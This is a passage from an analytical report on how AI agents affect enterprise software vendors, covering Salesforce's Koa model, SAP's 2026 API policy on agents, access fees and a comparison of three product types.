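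Compliance requirements haven't kept out well-funded start-ups. By September 2025, Harvey had 50 of the 100 law firms on The American Lawyer's list as customers. Abridge, whose software writes notes during medical appointments, sells to hospitals. Law firms and hospitals have strict duties of confidentiality, so these sales show that a new supplier can satisfy cautious buyers. But both products can work alongside an existing system of record, so the sales don't show that customers will replace one.

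Buying software also gives the customer a vendor to hold responsible for mistakes, but contracts commonly limit what the vendor has to pay, often to about a year's fees. If Larch miscalculated deposits on hundreds of leases, the tenants would make their claims against the property manager. The property manager might recover at most $50,000 from Larch, even if the mistake cost the manager $300,000.

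### Existing sales relationships

A large company may spend months approving a new supplier, but a supplier it already uses can add an AI product to the existing contract, perhaps at a discount. This access to customers becomes more valuable when software is cheap to write, because many more companies are trying to sell to the same customers.

Challengers get around established relationships by starting small. One support team can try an agent for a few weeks without replacing the company's main software. Torrijos and Hernandez report that Sierra acquired hundreds of large customers in about 18 months and that Decagon added more than 100. Established relationships didn't prevent those sales, but the figures don't show how much these customers cut their spending with older vendors.

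The effect may be easier to see in market share than in lost customers. According to Activant, the market for customer management software has been growing about 19% a year, while Salesforce has been growing only about 9%. If those rates continued for five years, a vendor growing at Salesforce's rate from 20% of the market would increase its sales by 54%, but its share would fall to less than 13%, even if it kept all its customers.

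AI companies still buy software from established vendors. Anthropic hires Salesforce developers and, according to Salesforce (2026), uses Salesforce as its preferred CRM, though the two companies also sell products together. Activant found that leading AI labs and makers of coding tools were also hiring people to work with Slack and HubSpot.

### Would a company replace its systems with a chatbot?

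In *AI Is Just (Currently Bad) Software*, the technology writer John Battelle (2026) thinks it is ludicrous that a company could tell Claude to build it a new supply chain system. He argues that AI is itself software, and that companies need time to fit it into the way they work. AI also handles long memory and complicated tasks poorly and is difficult to connect to a company's existing systems.

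Battelle's historical example is IBM, which went from selling office equipment to selling time on mainframe computers. An investor who sold IBM shares in the 1950s, expecting computers to replace typewriters, would have missed the company's best years. Battelle expects software companies to add AI to their products in the same way, and he sees the strong results that Cloudflare, Atlassian and Salesforce reported in the summer as a sign that this has begun.

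Battelle is persuasive on how slowly companies change. His point about reliability is weaker because, as he acknowledges, agents are improving quickly. IBM is also a convenient example, since it survived. He admits that thousands of companies disappeared in the dot-com crash and that software vendors which only defend a shrinking customer base will eventually fail. His argument is therefore a better defence of the software industry than of any particular company in it.

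Activant offers the best reply, which is that the chatbot only has to become the place where people work, not replace the supply chain system. Staff would ask Claude or ChatGPT to order more stock, and the agent would use the old system in the background. The agent's vendor would learn which data and functions matter, and could later offer its own database, designed for agents, to replace a system that few employees still saw.

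That last step is speculative, and Activant gives no example of a large company that has taken it. Activant also thinks the outcome depends on how many agents customers use. A company with 20 agents from different suppliers needs one trusted place for its data, which makes Salesforce more important. If one agent does nearly everything, Salesforce becomes one of several databases the agent can choose from. Activant compares this with Microsoft bundling Internet Explorer with Windows, which defeated its rival Netscape in about 18 months, mainly because users didn't have to choose a browser.

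### Vendors' own agents and models

Established vendors are trying to sell agents as well as databases. SAP announced more than 200 agents at its conference this spring, according to Huxiu. A vendor's own agent has an advantage because it can work inside the customer's existing permissions and rules. But if the agent works well, the customer may need fewer seats, and the vendor would lose revenue that a start-up doesn't have to protect.

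Most of these agents run on the AI labs' models, but in September Salesforce announced its own model, Koa. The company started with Nvidia's Nemotron and trained it further on invented business tasks from 14 industries, such as sending a support case to the right team (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce debuts Koa, a specialized model built to reason about CRM data*).

The training used two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good work. In group relative policy optimization, it tries the same task several times and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. The second method is useful for work with many steps, where checking the result is easier than writing out the ideal sequence.

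Salesforce says that in its own tests, Koa matched or beat several leading general-purpose models on CRM tasks, with a third as many errors. That could matter a lot for long tasks such as the ten-step lease renewal in the earlier example, where a third as many errors would raise the share of correct renewals from about 60% to 85%.

Rohan Kumar, who runs Salesforce's engineering, said the company trained Koa without customer data, using only synthetic data based on its 27 years of building CRM software. If so, knowing how businesses work mattered more for the training than holding their records. Start-ups can also learn how businesses work, though they would need time or experienced staff.

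Salesforce hosts Koa itself, so customers' data stays within its systems and it doesn't have to pay a lab for each token. But it still works closely with Anthropic, and in August the two launched Salesforce in Claude, which has 37 ready-made skills for sales work. Anthropic's *Salesforce in Claude* mentions reviewing possible deals and drafting updates to customer records, which salespeople would otherwise do on Salesforce's screens.

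Claude's changes still go through Salesforce. If a business requires a manager to approve discounts above 20%, Claude can propose a 30% discount, but Salesforce can enforce that requirement. The arrangement protects Salesforce's role in storing data and enforcing rules. It also gets salespeople used to working in Anthropic's product.

### Who controls agents' access to the data?

If people stop using a vendor's screens, access to its data may become the main thing it can charge for. Suppose a property manager gives all its staff an outside agent and keeps only 5 of its 50 Larch seats, for the people who check the work. Its yearly bill falls from $50,000 to $5,000, although the agent reads Larch's data constantly. If the agent makes 3 million requests a year, Larch could recover the lost $45,000 by charging 1.5 cents per request.

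How much Larch can charge depends on how easily the customer can leave. If a rival sells seats at the same price and lets agents in for free, the customer saves $45,000 a year by switching. If switching costs $60,000, the customer recovers the money in 16 months, but if agents reduce that cost to $24,000, it does so in just over six months. Access fees work best when leaving is still hard, so they are a poor substitute for other defences.

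SAP has set the strictest rules. *SAP API Policy 2026*, dated 27 April, bans AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls" unless they use routes SAP has approved. It also restricts large-scale copying of data. Customers can still use other companies' agents through the approved routes, and can use code they have written themselves if it follows the rules (SAP, 2026).

Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) urged heads of IT to push back before SAP began enforcing its ban on unapproved agents on 9 June. The patch SAP released that day closes only one interface for copying data in bulk, and customers can suspend the patch until 31 December 2026. SAP also promises to discuss problems with customers before restricting them. The wider ban therefore seems to rely mostly on contracts and monitoring for now.

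SAP says its API policy is meant to protect stability and security. An agent can make far more requests than a person, and chief executive Christian Klein said in ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* that SAP has to slow traffic when millions of requests arrive. SAP adds in a sponsored article that, in the week it published the policy, attackers compromised hundreds of software packages, including some used with its products. Both risks are real, but SAP could deal with overload by limiting the number of requests from any agent, whoever made it. Requiring approved routes also gives SAP a way to charge for access.

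Huxiu reports that SAP's gateway charges by the number of calls, which critics call an "agent tax". The free period for Joule Studio, SAP's tool for building agents, ends this year, and by September SAP hadn't announced a price for 2027. SAP representatives tried to reassure customers in a June webinar, saying "It's not about shutting doors", according to ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), but customers could still reasonably worry about the price of access.

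Salesforce looked more open in April, when it made its functions available to outside agents. The year before, it had stopped Glean and similar tools from indexing Slack messages, as CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI* notes. In October, The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that Salesforce planned to make companies register outside agents, a step toward charging for their use. According to LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026), Salesforce's pricing distinguished two kinds of agent by 3 December, and the more autonomous kind will use paid credits when it connects through Salesforce's MCP server.

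Such rules may be hard to enforce. At a recent conference, Salesforce demonstrated an agent that entered suppliers into SAP by itself. Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that Salesforce denied breaking SAP's policy because the agent had used the ordinary screens, not the restricted interfaces. Some experts thought this clearly violated the spirit of the policy, while others called it a gray area. If agents can click through screens as people do, a vendor that wants to restrict them has to detect them or rely on its contracts. The vendor might also sell only one seat for an agent that does the work of twenty people.

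Activant's warning about conflicting defences applies here too. Giving every agent access to a vendor's software helps its customers get used to working without the interface, but blocking agents gives customers a reason to choose a rival that allows them.

### Three products compared

The defences protect some products much better than others. This is a rough assessment of three typical ones.

| | Diagram tool | Customer service system, sold by seat | Accounting system |
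|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Separate files, easy to copy | Past conversations and open cases | Years of connected entries |
| Switching | Days | Months | Often a year or more |
| Links to other software | Few | Phone, chat and customer records | Banks, payroll, tax and purchasing |
| Compliance | Usually minor | Privacy rules | Audits and tax law |
| Sales relationship | Often a card payment | Contract, but many AI-native rivals | Long contract, with staff and accountants trained on it |
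| Main danger | Customers cancel | Customers cut seats | Outside agents win the new spending |

The diagram tool is the most exposed because it has almost none of the five defences. A general-purpose agent can draw a diagram while it writes the report that needs one, so the customer doesn't have to build or look for a replacement. A low price gives the tool some protection, since few people bother to cancel a $10-a-month subscription, but the vendor has little else to sell to those who do.

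The customer service vendor could lose more revenue than the diagram vendor in the short term. If all its customers stayed but cut 40% of their seats, it would lose 40% of its seat revenue, while a diagram tool that lost 15% of its customers would lose 15%. Simple queries are well suited to AI agents, and Sierra and Decagon are already competing for the work. But the customer service vendor has past conversations to learn from, existing contracts and an AI agent of its own to offer, so it has a fair chance of winning back some of the lost revenue.

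The accounting system is the safest. An auditor must be able to trace a figure in the accounts to an invoice, and the same invoice must produce the same entry every time. A language model can read the invoice and suggest the entry, but the company still needs a program that applies fixed rules and keeps the history. The vendor might lose the licences for clerks who used to type in invoices, and another company's agent might earn the money for reading them, but the vendor would probably still supply the ledger in ten years.
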